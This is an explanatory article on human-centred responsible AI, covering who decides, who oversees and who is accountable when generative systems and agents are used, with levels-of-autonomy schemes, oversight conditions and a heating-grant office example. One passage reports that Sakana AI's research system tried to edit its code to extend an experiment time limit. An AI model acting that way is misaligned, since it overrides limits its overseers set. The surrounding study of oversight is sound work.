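# Human-centred responsible AI: who decides, who oversees and who is accountable when generative systems are used

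## What is human-centred responsible AI, and what does it ask?

Human-centred responsible AI is a research agenda in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers. Its researchers design and study artificial intelligence (AI) around people's needs and rights, and try to find and reduce its harms. Much of their work concerns who should have authority over decisions made with AI, how people can oversee it, and who must answer for what it does. The name is recent, but Tahaei, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) traced the concern to Lucy Suchman's 1987 book on human-machine communication and a 1996 article on bias in computer systems by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum. Their paper, *Human-Centered Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, proposed the first meeting under that name. They noted that research communities use different words for related topics, and they deliberately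 left the term loose to attract people from several of those communities.

### People, generative systems and agents

Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI) build prototypes, interview the people who will use them, watch those people at work and run experiments. Their best-known conference, the Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems (CHI), dates from 1982. An engineer who has built a tool to detect diabetes from retina scans will want to know how often it is right, while an HCI researcher will also want to know whether it fits a nurse's working day and whether a clinic with little money can produce sharp enough images. Tahaei and colleagues used this example to argue that a tool can be useful in principle and still fail its intended users.

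For years, most of the AI systems that HCI researchers studied produced a score, a label or a ranking, such as a credit score or a defendant's estimated risk of reoffending. Generative systems produce open-ended output such as text, code or images. Chatbots like ChatGPT run on large language models, which developers train on very large collections of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions. Their text is harder to check than a score, which has a fixed range and can often be compared with what later happened. A page of fluent text can contain one false sentence among twenty true ones.

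An agent is a generative system that turns a goal into steps and carries them out with the software tools it is given, such as a web browser or a mail program. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write the next command, until the task is finished or someone stops it. Unlike a chatbot, whose wrong answers have no effect until a person acts on them, an agent may send a mistaken email before anyone has checked it.

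### How the agenda formed

The series of meetings began with fairness. By 2020, computer scientists had written many statistical definitions of a fair algorithm. In *Human-Centered Approaches to Fair and Responsible AI*, a workshop proposal for CHI, Lee, Weller and colleagues (2020) argued that a system can satisfy such a definition and still strike people as unfair, because the process is unfair or because it ignores what a community values. They noted that AI conferences had held fairness workshops but HCI conferences had not. They planned for 20 participants to work on cases such as credit scoring, criminal sentencing and the assignment of children to schools. Their topics already included the biases of people who take part in automated decisions, ways for affected people to join in design, and auditing. In 2021 and 2022, Upol Ehsan and colleagues followed with CHI workshops on explainable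 AI, meaning methods that give people reasons for a system's output.

The 2023 meeting was a special interest group, a discussion session at CHI open to people at the conference and planned for 75 minutes. More than 100 people came and formed 12 groups. In the slides that the Human-Centered Responsible AI Special Interest Group (2023) published afterwards, one group wrote that responsibility for the content and decisions of AI was "currently very murky" because the law had not caught up. Another asked how to make the chain of accountability visible when universities use algorithms to flag students for support. A third imagined itself as the outside evaluator of a health service's tool for predicting lung disease, whose developers had run fairness software and reported that patients showed no interest in taking part. The group decided to block the tool until patients and others had a proper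 say. The group on theory wrote that responsible AI had no established or widely used theory. The schedule gave the groups about 20 minutes for this work, so the slides are a record of the specialists' concerns and not research findings.

A year later the agenda had narrowed. In their proposal for the second meeting, *Implications of Regulations on the Use of AI and Generative AI*, Constantinides, Tahaei and colleagues (2024) named decision-making authority, human oversight and accountability among the questions that had become pressing. They attributed this to the rapid advance of generative AI and the arrival of regulation such as the EU's AI Act. The proposal also covered sustainability, chiefly AI systems' energy use and the carbon footprint of training large models. The website of the Human-Centered Responsible AI Special Interest Group lists both meetings but links to results only from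 the first.

Eleven of the sixteen organisers in 2023 worked for companies: Nokia Bell Labs, Google, Meta, Microsoft Research, IBM Research and the consultancy PwC. The other five came from the universities of Glasgow, Edinburgh and Maryland, Northeastern University and the University of Texas at Austin. In 2024 there were again sixteen organisers. Microsoft and the University of Texas at Austin were no longer represented, and eBay, the International Computer Science Institute and Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, had joined. Including company employees brought in people who know first-hand how companies build AI. It also meant that employees of developers, the organisations that build AI systems, helped to frame the questions about developers' accountability. Academics can also have financial ties to technology companies. *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered,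 Ethical, and Responsible AI* (Tahaei, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 149 academics at four prestigious North American universities, in which about half of those with known funding sources had taken money from large technology companies.

### What researchers had studied by 2023

That review is also a useful record of the field just before its attention shifted to generative systems. In May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT, Tahaei and colleagues searched the proceedings of four conferences. CHI and CSCW are long-established HCI conferences, and CSCW focuses on technology for groups and organisations. FAccT and AIES are younger and specialise in the ethics and social effects of AI. The researchers searched for the phrases "human-centered AI", "ethical AI" and "responsible AI" (or the same with "artificial intelligence" written out). They read the 190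 full research papers among the results and dropped 26 as irrelevant, leaving 164, of which 68 came from CHI.

They sorted the papers into six themes. A paper could belong to several, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Theme | Papers | Share | What the papers dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 94 | 57% | Guidelines, auditing tools, responsibility, the right to challenge a decision |
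| Fairness | 71 | 43% | Bias in data and models, what people judge to be fair |
| Explainability | 41 | 25% | Reasons for a system's output and whether they help |
| Human flourishing | 23 | 14% | Well-being of users and of the workers who label data |
| Privacy | 19 | 12% | Monitoring at work, data sharing |
| Security | 10 | 6% | Resistance to attack, details that explanations give away |

Just over half of the papers, 85 (52%), were qualitative, using interviews, workshops, user studies and similar methods. Another 25 (15%) were quantitative, for example surveys and analyses of usage logs, and 20 (12%) mixed the two. The rest were theoretical papers (21, or 13%), reviews (8, or 5%) and papers that combined review with theory (5, or 3%). This mix of methods is good for learning what people fear and want from AI, but much less suited to measuring how often a person in charge of a system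 misses its mistakes.

Tahaei and colleagues thought the focus on governance and fairness left researchers badly prepared for unforeseen consequences, and they asked for more work on privacy, security, human flourishing and explainability. The public might share some of these priorities. An earlier survey, cited by the organisers of the 2023 meeting, found that a representative sample of Americans was more likely to value safety, privacy and performance, while people who work on AI put fairness, dignity and inclusiveness first. The review also found the research uneven in whom it studied. Of the papers reviewed, 47 were set in North America, 3 in Africa and 1 in Oceania, and 28 gave no location. Of the 103 papers that described their participants at all, 10 reported ethnicity and 3 income.

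Oversight is not among the six themes. Parts of it appear under governance, which most papers discussed in general terms, and under fairness, where a few studies looked at people and algorithms deciding together. The gap is partly due to the search, which could find only papers that used one of the chosen phrases. Psychologists and engineers had studied for decades how people supervise automation in cockpits and nuclear plants, but they had little reason to use the phrase "responsible AI". The review's cases are also dated, covering child-protection screening, loans, staff scheduling and management of employees. ChatGPT appears mainly as a research assistant. The researchers gave it the 164 abstracts and got back a set of themes in under two hours, but judged them too general to replace months of reading.

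### The turn to oversight

In the summer of 2025, researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law spent a week on human oversight of AI at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre that hosts computer science seminars. Two workshops grew out of that week. Schrills, Kahr and colleagues (2026), in *AI CHAOS! 1st Workshop on the Challenges for Human Oversight*, planned the first for the March 2026 conference on Intelligent User Interfaces in Cyprus. They grouped the accepted papers under the psychology of oversight, oversight shared by several people, and the governance and design of oversight. Khadar, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *AI CHAOS! 2nd Workshop on the Challenges for Human Oversight*, brought the second to the CHI conference in Barcelona that April.

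Khadar and colleagues described human oversight as supervision by at least one person who is prepared and empowered to monitor a system and intervene when necessary, so as to substantially reduce its risks. They warned that badly designed oversight gives a false sense of safety and hides who is accountable, and they wanted HCI researchers to settle whether human oversight is desirable in a given case before asking how to design it. One of their six core research questions was how organisations assign oversight duties and accountability and make those assignments visible. The organisers had also changed. People at universities or research centres filled all seventeen places on the two teams, and no technology company was represented.

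Their examples were still mostly the older kind of system, in medicine, driving, policing and hiring. Agents were the subject of other workshops among the 69 that CHI 2026 (2025) listed. In one, Philipp Spitzer and colleagues pointed out that when several agents work behind a single interface, it becomes hard to tell which of them produced a given outcome. Scoring systems rarely posed this problem, because workers could see which system handled which task. The explainability series from 2021 returned with agents in its title, and environmental responsibility, a side topic in 2024, had its own workshop. Work on agents and work on human oversight are still not fully connected. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2026), the report of the Dagstuhl week, included highly autonomous agents among the things people must oversee, but Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, one of the legal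 scholars there, listed how to do so as an open question.

### Three roles in one office

Decision authority, oversight and accountability are easy to confuse, so an invented case may help. A city office that awards heating grants uses an agent to read each application, check it against income records and draft a letter of approval or refusal. A caseworker reads the draft and signs it, which puts the grant or refusal into effect. The caseworker therefore holds decision authority, the right to make a choice that takes effect. A person or an organisation can hold that right, and either can delegate it to a system.

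A supervisor watches the daily refusal rate, reads a sample of drafts, and can correct the agent or switch it off, but she does not decide applications herself. Her work is human oversight, which means monitoring a system, judging what it does, and correcting or stopping it. The caseworker, who approves every letter, is usually called a human "in the loop", and the supervisor is called a human "on the loop". The head of the office does neither job. But when the city council wants to know why a pensioner went without heating, she has to explain and justify what the office did, and the council can order her to put it right or dismiss her. Accountability is a relation of this kind, in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another that can judge it and impose consequences.

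Now suppose that the city revises its form and the agent misreads the new version. It drafts refusals for pensioners who qualify, and the caseworker signs forty of them before the supervisor notices the refusal rate and halts the agent. This raises three separate questions: whether a caseworker with a pile of drafts was the right person to decide these cases, whether the supervisor had the time and the figures to catch the fault by the fifth letter, and what the head of the office owes the forty households. The head may also want an explanation from the software firm, which may have built its agent on another company's model. In *How Could AI Supply Chain Research Shape HCI Inquiries And Vice-Versa?*, Cha, Attard-Frost and colleagues (2026) complained that HCI research has looked mostly at end users and developers and has overlooked much of this supply chain.

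Suppose next that the office lets the agent send approvals without a signature. The agent now has decision authority over approvals. The supervisor's job is harder because nobody else reads those letters before they go out. The head of the office still answers to the council, since the council cannot dismiss an agent.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that also came out of the Dagstuhl week, separates the first two roles in a similar way. It distinguishes a task layer, where people and the AI system do the work, from an oversight layer, where people watch that work and step in. In its hospital example, a radiologist uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in a brain scan and makes the diagnosis, while a senior radiologist audits such decisions and a safety officer checks whether the tool is getting worse over time. But the framework also counts a radiologist's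 correction of an AI-written report for a single patient as oversight, so one person can hold both roles. This is common with generative systems, where the person who sets an agent to work is often the only one watching it. If the result is bad, that person may have judged badly or missed a fault, and it may be hard to tell which.

It is harder to say who oversees private use. Langer and colleagues did not regard a patient who talks to a mental-health chatbot as oversight personnel. At the same seminar, Motahhare Eslami of Carnegie Mellon University argued that ordinary users are capable auditors who find and document harms that expert audits miss. Both views can be right, because Eslami's users expose failures after encountering them and have no authority to stop the system. The patient at home decides what to do with the chatbot's advice, but no one oversees the conversation as it happens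 unless the company that runs the chatbot has someone monitoring it.

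## Who should decide, the person or the system?

The city office in the heating-grant example could use its agent in many ways. It could use it only to look up income records, or it could let it send every letter without telling anyone. Engineers have been classifying such arrangements for decades. The best-known scale, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, has ten levels, and the computer's share of the work grows with each level.

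| Level | What the computer does | In the heating office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The caseworker reads the file and writes the letter |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The agent lists full grant, part grant, refusal and a request for more papers |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It drops the options that the file rules out |
| 4 | Recommends one | It recommends refusal |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The letter goes out once the caseworker signs |
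| 6 | Acts unless the person objects in time | The letter goes out at five o'clock unless she stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person | She gets a copy of each letter afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person if asked | She can look a letter up |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person if it decides to | She hears only of letters that the agent picks out |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | She hears nothing |

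If a caseworker is ill for a week, the agent's letters stay unsent at level 5 but all go out at level 6, because the caseworker's silence counts as consent there. The agent is no more capable at level 6. From level 7 upwards, letters take effect before anyone has looked at them, so the system holds the decision authority.

The scale became more influential than its inventors intended. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Sheridan, two decades later, as surprised by how seriously people had taken its descriptions. By then Sheridan had helped to refine them. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, wanted to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. They separated gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each with its own level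 from fully manual to fully automatic. They wanted designers to consider first how a given division of work affects the people involved, because automation changes human work rather than simply replacing it.

The heating office's agent fetches income records and compares them with the limit unsupervised. It then recommends one outcome and sends nothing until the caseworker signs. Automation is high for the first two functions and low for the last. If the agent has fetched last year's income, the recommendation will look justified and the caseworker will sign a wrong letter. A rule that reserves the final step for a person does not prevent this error, even though it appears to leave the decision with the caseworker.

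### Can automation and human control both be high?

The ten levels treat control as a fixed quantity, so that the person loses whatever the machine gains. Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thought this misled designers. He drew automation and human control as two separate axes and argued that designers should often aim high on both. For example, a phone camera sets the focus and exposure and corrects for shaking hands, while its owner chooses the picture. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the owner can tap the person on the screen to change the focus.

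Shneiderman's most detailed example is a pump for pain medicine. A simple drip delivers a fixed dose, with little automation and little control. A machine that picks the dose from body sensors is more automated, but its sensors cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. A trigger gives the patient control, but it must lock for six to ten minutes between doses to prevent an overdose. In the pump he preferred, the patient squeezes the trigger for relief, software works out a suitable dose, and staff in a control centre watch hundreds of pumps for faults.

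He made exceptions for tasks that call for full automation or full human control. An airbag has to act before anyone could approve it, and people who play the piano or bake usually want to do it themselves. He also warned against too much automation and too much human control. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX believed that its MCAS flight-control software could not fail, although it relied on a single sensor. They left it out of the manual, and pilots received no training in overriding it. A train driver with unlimited control can take a curve too fast, so some railways install automatic limits. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a recent restatement of the framework, calls these two dangers over-automation and over-control.

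The pump works because dosing involves several decisions. The patient decides when to ask for relief and the software decides how much to give, but they could not both have the last word on how much. Likewise, the agent and the caseworker in the heating office cannot both have the last word on refusing a pensioner's grant. Mistakes in most of Shneiderman's examples are also quick and easy to correct. A photographer sees a blurred face at once, whereas an agent may work for an hour and send a dozen emails before its user looks. Shneiderman called for objective measures of control and automation, without which a company can easily describe its own product as high on both.

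### Which tasks do people want to hand over?

People may want to keep doing a task even when a machine could do it. An aspiring novelist, for example, gains little from software that writes the novel. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, measured how much people wanted AI involved in 100 tasks, from jury service to house cleaning. They recruited Americans on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and showed each of them one task. Half were asked to imagine doing the task themselves, and half to imagine asking someone else, such as a doctor, to do it. Participants chose among four arrangements: no AI (scored 1), a person leading with AI help (2), AI leading with human help (3), and full automation (4). Lubars and Tan kept 992 responses, about ten per task.

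| Task | Who would do it | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling an important business meeting | The respondent | 3.0 |
| Diagnosing flu | Someone else | 2.4 |
| Deciding whom to hire | Someone else | 2.2 |
| Diagnosing cancer | Someone else | 2.0 |
| Deciding whom to hire | The respondent | 1.8 |
| Judging a defendant's risk of reoffending | Someone else | 1.8 |
| Reading bedtime stories to one's child | The respondent | 1.8 |
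| Serving on a jury | The respondent | 1.4 |
| Explaining a cancer diagnosis and the treatment options | Someone else | 1.4 |

None of the 100 tasks averaged 3.5 or more, the mark for full automation. Respondents most often wanted a person to lead with help from AI. They were more willing to delegate when they trusted the machine's ability (a correlation of 0.52 for their own tasks and 0.59 for other people's) and when they trusted it to protect their interests (0.48 and 0.52). They were less willing when a task needed social skill or creativity. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, neither the riskiness of a task nor the wish for an explanation was clearly related to willingness to delegate.

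Each average in the table comes from about five people's answers, so small differences between tasks mean little. Respondents also disagreed widely, most of all about cleaning the house and breaking up with a partner. The survey predates ChatGPT, and the link with trust in ability suggests that people would delegate more today. The survey cannot show how much more, because someone who rejects an AI juror may doubt its competence or may think that no machine should convict a person. Better systems would persuade only people who doubt the AI's competence. The survey also didn't have anyone hand over a real task and live with the result.

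### Five roles for the user of an agent

Lubars and Tan offered two ways for a person and a system to share a task, which is too few for agents that work through a task in dozens of steps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the role left to the user.

| Level and role | Who plans | Who acts | How the user can stop or change the work |
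|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | User | User, with help from the agent | The agent acts only when the user asks or accepts a suggestion |
| 2. Collaborator | Both | Both, often at the same time | Edit the plan, or take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Agent, with the user's advice | Agent | Pause it and request changes, but not take over |
| 4. Approver | Agent | Agent | Refuse when the agent asks for permission |
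| 5. Observer | Agent | Agent | Use an emergency off-switch |

Their running example is a request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT's release. An operator does the research herself, and the agent suggests search terms when she opens the browser and offers to complete her code when she opens a data file. A collaborator gets a draft plan from the agent and rewrites it. She might leave the reading to the agent and do the data analysis herself. When the agent reaches a paywalled article, it tells her, and she decides whether the article is worth the trouble.

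A user acting as a consultant can ask to see the research questions before the agent touches any data, but the agent revises the plan itself. She can comment on its findings but cannot edit them. An approver sees the plan but has no say in it. The agent chooses the datasets and returns to her when it needs a password or confirmation that the report will be a bulleted list. An observer receives a finished report with charts and can read a log of how the agent produced it.

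Feng and colleagues thought the operator's role suited high-stakes work by experts, and the approver's role suited jobs with many small decisions where a mistake does little harm. They were wary of level 5, because small errors can build up over many steps when nobody intervenes. They could justify it in a sealed test environment, or where the material is so complex that a user's interventions would make the result worse.

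### Why separate autonomy from capability?

The agent in this example has the same model, tools and computer at every level. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user, so developers choose how much it has. They can require a very capable agent to ask before every step, or let a simple one run unchecked calculations all day. On this view, a developer whose agent acts without asking has made a choice, and others can ask for the reason. If autonomy simply grew with capability, the developer could present that behaviour as the natural result of progress.

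Researchers do not agree on this use of the word "autonomy". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) treats autonomy as a capacity to operate without outside guidance. *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) is closer to Feng and colleagues. It treats autonomy as authority that someone assigns for a particular task and setting, and divides it into four parts: carrying out a task, breaking it into smaller ones, starting new ones, and changing who works with whom. The heating office could let its agent draft letters without letting it open new investigations into applicants. Treating autonomy as assigned authority is more useful for the question of who should decide, because being able to act alone does not give a person or a system the right to do so.

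An agent's autonomy is hard to separate from its capability in practice. Feng and colleagues want outside bodies to certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. To find an agent's level, they suggest running it first without help, then adding help from a user until it passes a set of tasks. This test partly measures capability, because a stronger model would pass with less help and so get a higher level, even if its developer had designed it to consult the user just as often as a weaker one.

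### Can the person perform the role?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, object that schemes of this kind name a role without considering the mental work it takes. An approver has to judge each request as an expert would, foresee side effects, and remember the agent's plan and what it has already done. They argue that current interfaces are not built to support this. An operator has followed the work from the start, while an approver must reconstruct what led to each request, so the user's burden may not shrink from level 1 to level 5 as it appears to.

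Feng and colleagues partly anticipated this. They listed "rubber stamping" as an open problem for approvers, and asked how an agent could know which of its actions are important enough to need approval. But a developer can assign the role of approver without solving either problem. People may also not know that they have a role. Lassiter and Bent cite a study in which some users of agents misunderstood when they needed to take over. Mitchell and colleagues' claim about what approvers can manage comes from a position paper, so it needs experimental support. Experiments on approval prompts and on people's ability to notice errors are directly relevant.

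In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh distinguish delegating action from delegating discretion. A driver delegates an action to an airbag, whose designers fixed in advance what it does and when. Someone who gives an agent a goal also delegates discretion, the judgement about how to reach it. In 2024 the company Sakana AI tested a system for automating research and gave its experiments a time limit. When some ran over, the system should have made them faster. Instead it tried to edit the code to extend the limit, which its users would have ruled out if they had thought of it.

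People often approve an agent's action without reviewing the discretion it involves. In the research example, the approver consents to a login and to the format of the report, while the agent decides which datasets count as evidence. In the heating office, the caseworker who signs a letter approves sending it, but may never learn that the agent had to decide whether money from a pensioner's son counts as income. Passi and Singh saw the same difficulty in a computational biology laboratory, where cleaning the data or removing outliers can involve judgements that determine the result. They accept that users cannot review every action, since an agent would then lose most of its value. An organisation therefore has to decide which judgements it is willing to delegate, and it cannot do this by choosing a level of autonomy alone.

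### When the system is more accurate

On some tasks the system's judgement is better than a person's, which calls into question the assumption so far that a person's judgement is worth protecting. In October 2026 the journal *Science* published a Microsoft study of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which several simulated doctors propose diagnoses, debate them and check one another. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%. Park (2026), in *의사보다 낫네* ("Better Than a Doctor"), adds that there were 304 hard cases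 and that physicians without reference materials solved 22% of them.

If these results held in a hospital, always using the physician's answer would mean 47 more wrong diagnoses in every 100 hard cases than using the system's. Letting physicians make the final decision with the system's advice would not necessarily prevent these errors. If physicians followed their own judgement at every disagreement, accuracy would stay at 36%. The advice improves accuracy only when physicians accept it in cases where they are wrong and the system is right. Experiments on combined human and AI accuracy can test how well people recognise those cases.

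The study was a simulation and does not yet show that patients would do better, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out. Microsoft is starting a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Park also reports an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams would handle cases this hard in a real hospital. This objection weakens the comparison on rare diseases more than the one on ordinary emergencies, where the system also had a large lead.

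Even a perfect diagnostic record would not settle who should make every decision, because some decisions have no right answer against which to measure accuracy. Whether a tumour is malignant is a matter of fact, but whether a patient should accept months of severe side effects for a modest chance of living longer depends on what she values. Diagnosing the tumour correctly gives a system no special standing to make that choice. In *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) hold as a principle that people should set the basic goals and make the critical decisions, however capable agents become. This is convincing for goals, but less so for a critical decision that depends on a fact the system gets right far more often than people do.

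A system could have good values and still lack the legitimacy to make a decision. A jury's verdict has authority partly because of who the jurors are and how they reached it. A machine that convicted the same people would not have the same right to do so, even if it never made a mistake. Legitimacy matters far more in courts and public offices than in reading a medical scan. It also raises the question of what say affected people should have in setting up systems that make these decisions.

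A system can also fail on cases unlike those it was tested on. Shneiderman recounts that Google Flu Trends at first predicted flu outbreaks successfully, but Google withdrew the website after two years because its programmers had not foreseen changes in search algorithms, users' behaviour and society. Agents make this problem harder because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, nobody can list all their possible sequences of actions in advance. But people do badly on unfamiliar cases too, as physicians did when they scored 36% on rare diseases. Unfamiliarity is a reason to keep a person in charge only if that person can recognise that a case is new and respond better than the system would, such as by ordering more tests or consulting a specialist.

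These replies support dividing a decision into parts. A hospital that has had good results using the system on its own patients could let the system's diagnosis stand unless someone finds a specific reason to doubt it, and leave the choice of treatment to the patient and her doctor.

### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, Utah went further and began a one-year pilot in which software from Nolla Health issues first-time prescriptions for acne (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). The software can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the software's decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

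On the 1978 scale, the pilot starts at level 5, where the system acts if a person approves, and moves to level 7, where it acts and then reports. The decision therefore passes from a physician to the software after the 100th patient. The physician may still read the same file and form the same opinion, but the prescription is already in force, so she now oversees the decision rather than making it. Feng and colleagues' levels fit the pilot less well because they describe what the user does, and the user here is the patient, whose role stays much the same throughout.

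The short list limits what the software can choose, and a poor choice of skin cream is usually easier to correct than a poor choice of cancer drug. The software must still determine whether the patient has acne, which can look like other conditions such as rosacea.

How much the early stages can reveal depends partly on how many prescriptions the physician checks. If she finds no errors in 100, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 without an error, the limit falls to about 0.6%. Both figures hold only if she notices every error and later patients resemble the earlier ones. Checking only a sample reveals less. Suppose the software writes 200 prescriptions a week, two of them wrong, and the physician reads 20. She has about a one in five chance of seeing at least one of the mistakes. She would notice a fault that affected half the patients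 at once, but she could miss a rare one for weeks.

Utah lets the system handle prescriptions but holds the company accountable for it. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) exempts Nolla Health from certain rules for twelve months and states that the exemption is not an endorsement of the company's technology. Nolla Health is fully responsible for monitoring the system and may not use the exemption for services outside its proposal. Its terms of service may not limit its liability for harm caused by the system's output, and a patient who suffers physical harm can still seek any remedy available under the laws that the agreement leaves in place.

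## What does a person need in order to oversee an AI system?

Suppose the heating office requires its caseworker to sign 30 of the agent's draft letters an hour. She needs eight minutes to check a draft against the application and the income records, and half a minute to glance at the letter alone. In an hour she can check six letters and glance at the other 24. Over a six-hour day she goes through 180 drafts. If one in twenty is wrong, nine contain a mistake. If only a full check exposes a mistake and she picks the letters to check at random, she will catch about two of the nine and sign the rest.

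On paper the caseworker has complete control, because no letter leaves without her signature. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) call a required approval a gate, since the process produces nothing without it. They call a person who can stop letters that would otherwise go out automatically a switch. The gate and the switch are neighbouring levels on the 1978 scale, 5 and 6, but Baum and Laux argue that the person's role differs in kind. In their view, only the switch can be what the law calls human oversight, and only if the person is prepared and able to intervene effectively. An approval is still a gate when signing has become routine, so a signed letter is no evidence that anyone read it. The caseworker has both roles, because she makes the decision and the office also relies on her to catch the agent's mistakes.

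### Power, knowledge, self-control and motive

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the view that oversight is meant to reduce risk. They count an overseer as effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. The caseworker has it as long as a draft she rejects stays unsent. If the software passes rejected drafts from one caseworker to the next until somebody signs, she has only a "pseudo-option", like a stop button that does not work. An option is still real if using it costs her something, such as a bonus for meeting the quota.

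Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the agent is doing, what could go wrong, and what she can do about it. Her knowledge need not be perfect, but she needs the income records as well as the letter, or she will miss errors such as the use of last year's income. She may open any record, but the quota leaves her no time to do so for 24 out of 30 letters.

Self-control means she can choose any course of action open to her and carry it out. Someone who is drugged or badly short of sleep may lack it, and so may someone with a very dull job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person watching a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job in which so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander. A caseworker on her 150th letter of the day is in a similar position. If the agent's drafts have caused no trouble for months, she may also develop what psychologists call "learned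 carelessness" and stop checking them.

An overseer also needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce risks while giving due weight to other interests. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could meet the other three conditions and use them to mark down applicants of colour. Conflicts between roles are a more ordinary problem. If the office judges the caseworker by the number of letters she signs, she has a reason not to look for mistakes. Having to explain her decisions could make her more careful, but if she has to file a report only when she overrides the agent, she may let doubtful letters through. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which drew on workshops and research into job design, acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions, but suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions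 more likely.

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for the outcome if, and only if, she meets the first three conditions. The office therefore cannot set a quota that rules out proper checks and then blame the caseworker for the letters she had no time to check. People also seem to feel less responsible when they have no real choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment involving a drone crash, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash than participants who had one. This is evidence about how responsible people feel, which may differ from how responsible they are.

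The definition deliberately leaves open how much power or knowledge is enough, because overseeing a factory robot and overseeing an admissions tool require different amounts. Gaube and colleagues instead judge oversight effective if it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In the benefit office, the least demanding is for the caseworker to take over when the agent cannot read a form. The second is for her to spot drafts that are wrong. The most demanding is for her and the agent together to make fewer mistakes than either would alone, which also requires her to leave correct drafts as they are. A caseworker might meet any reasonable reading of the four conditions and still fall short of this last standard, and the office could find this out only by counting her mistakes.

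### What changes when the system is an agent

Passi and Singh, writing specifically about agents, list knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention as what a person needs for oversight. Knowledge concerns what the system can do and where it tends to fail. Observation means seeing and understanding what it is doing in a particular case, including the intermediate steps. Sterz and colleagues put both under epistemic access, but separating them is useful because training can supply only knowledge. A caseworker may know from training that the agent sometimes confuses income before and after tax, but still be unable to see which figure it used in the letter she is checking.

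Control and intervention are likewise two parts of causal power. Control includes limits that a user sets on the agent's tools, data and permitted actions. Intervention means pausing, redirecting or shutting down the agent, or undoing its work, before small errors grow. Passi and Singh argue that intervention depends on control, knowledge and observation, since a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. In the systems they observed, builders had focused on intervention and sometimes control, and neglected knowledge and observation. One reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

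A complete record of what an AI system did can be too long for a person to use. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two of the cities where US presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. To answer, the agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

To see what each condition contributes, imagine first a well-run office. The caseworker has eight minutes for each letter, sees the whole file and a readable summary of the agent's steps, and knows its weak points. She can stop any letter and change which records the agent uses. The office then takes away one thing at a time:

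- **Time:** it imposes the quota of 30 letters an hour.
- **Information:** it shows her only the finished letter and gives her no training on the agent.
- **Authority:** it passes rejected drafts to her colleagues until one of them signs, and lets only the software firm change the agent's settings.

| Condition | Without time | Without information | Without authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sterz and colleagues* | | | |
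| Causal power | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Epistemic access | Fails for most letters | Fails | Holds |
| Self-control | Weakens as she tires | Holds | Holds |
| Fitting intentions | At risk if her pay depends on speed | Hold | At risk if she gives up trying |
| *Passi and Singh* | | | |
| Knowledge | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Observation | Fails for most letters | Fails | Holds |
| Control | Holds | Holds in name, but she cannot tell what to restrict | Fails |
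| Timely intervention | Fails for most letters | Fails, except by luck | Fails |

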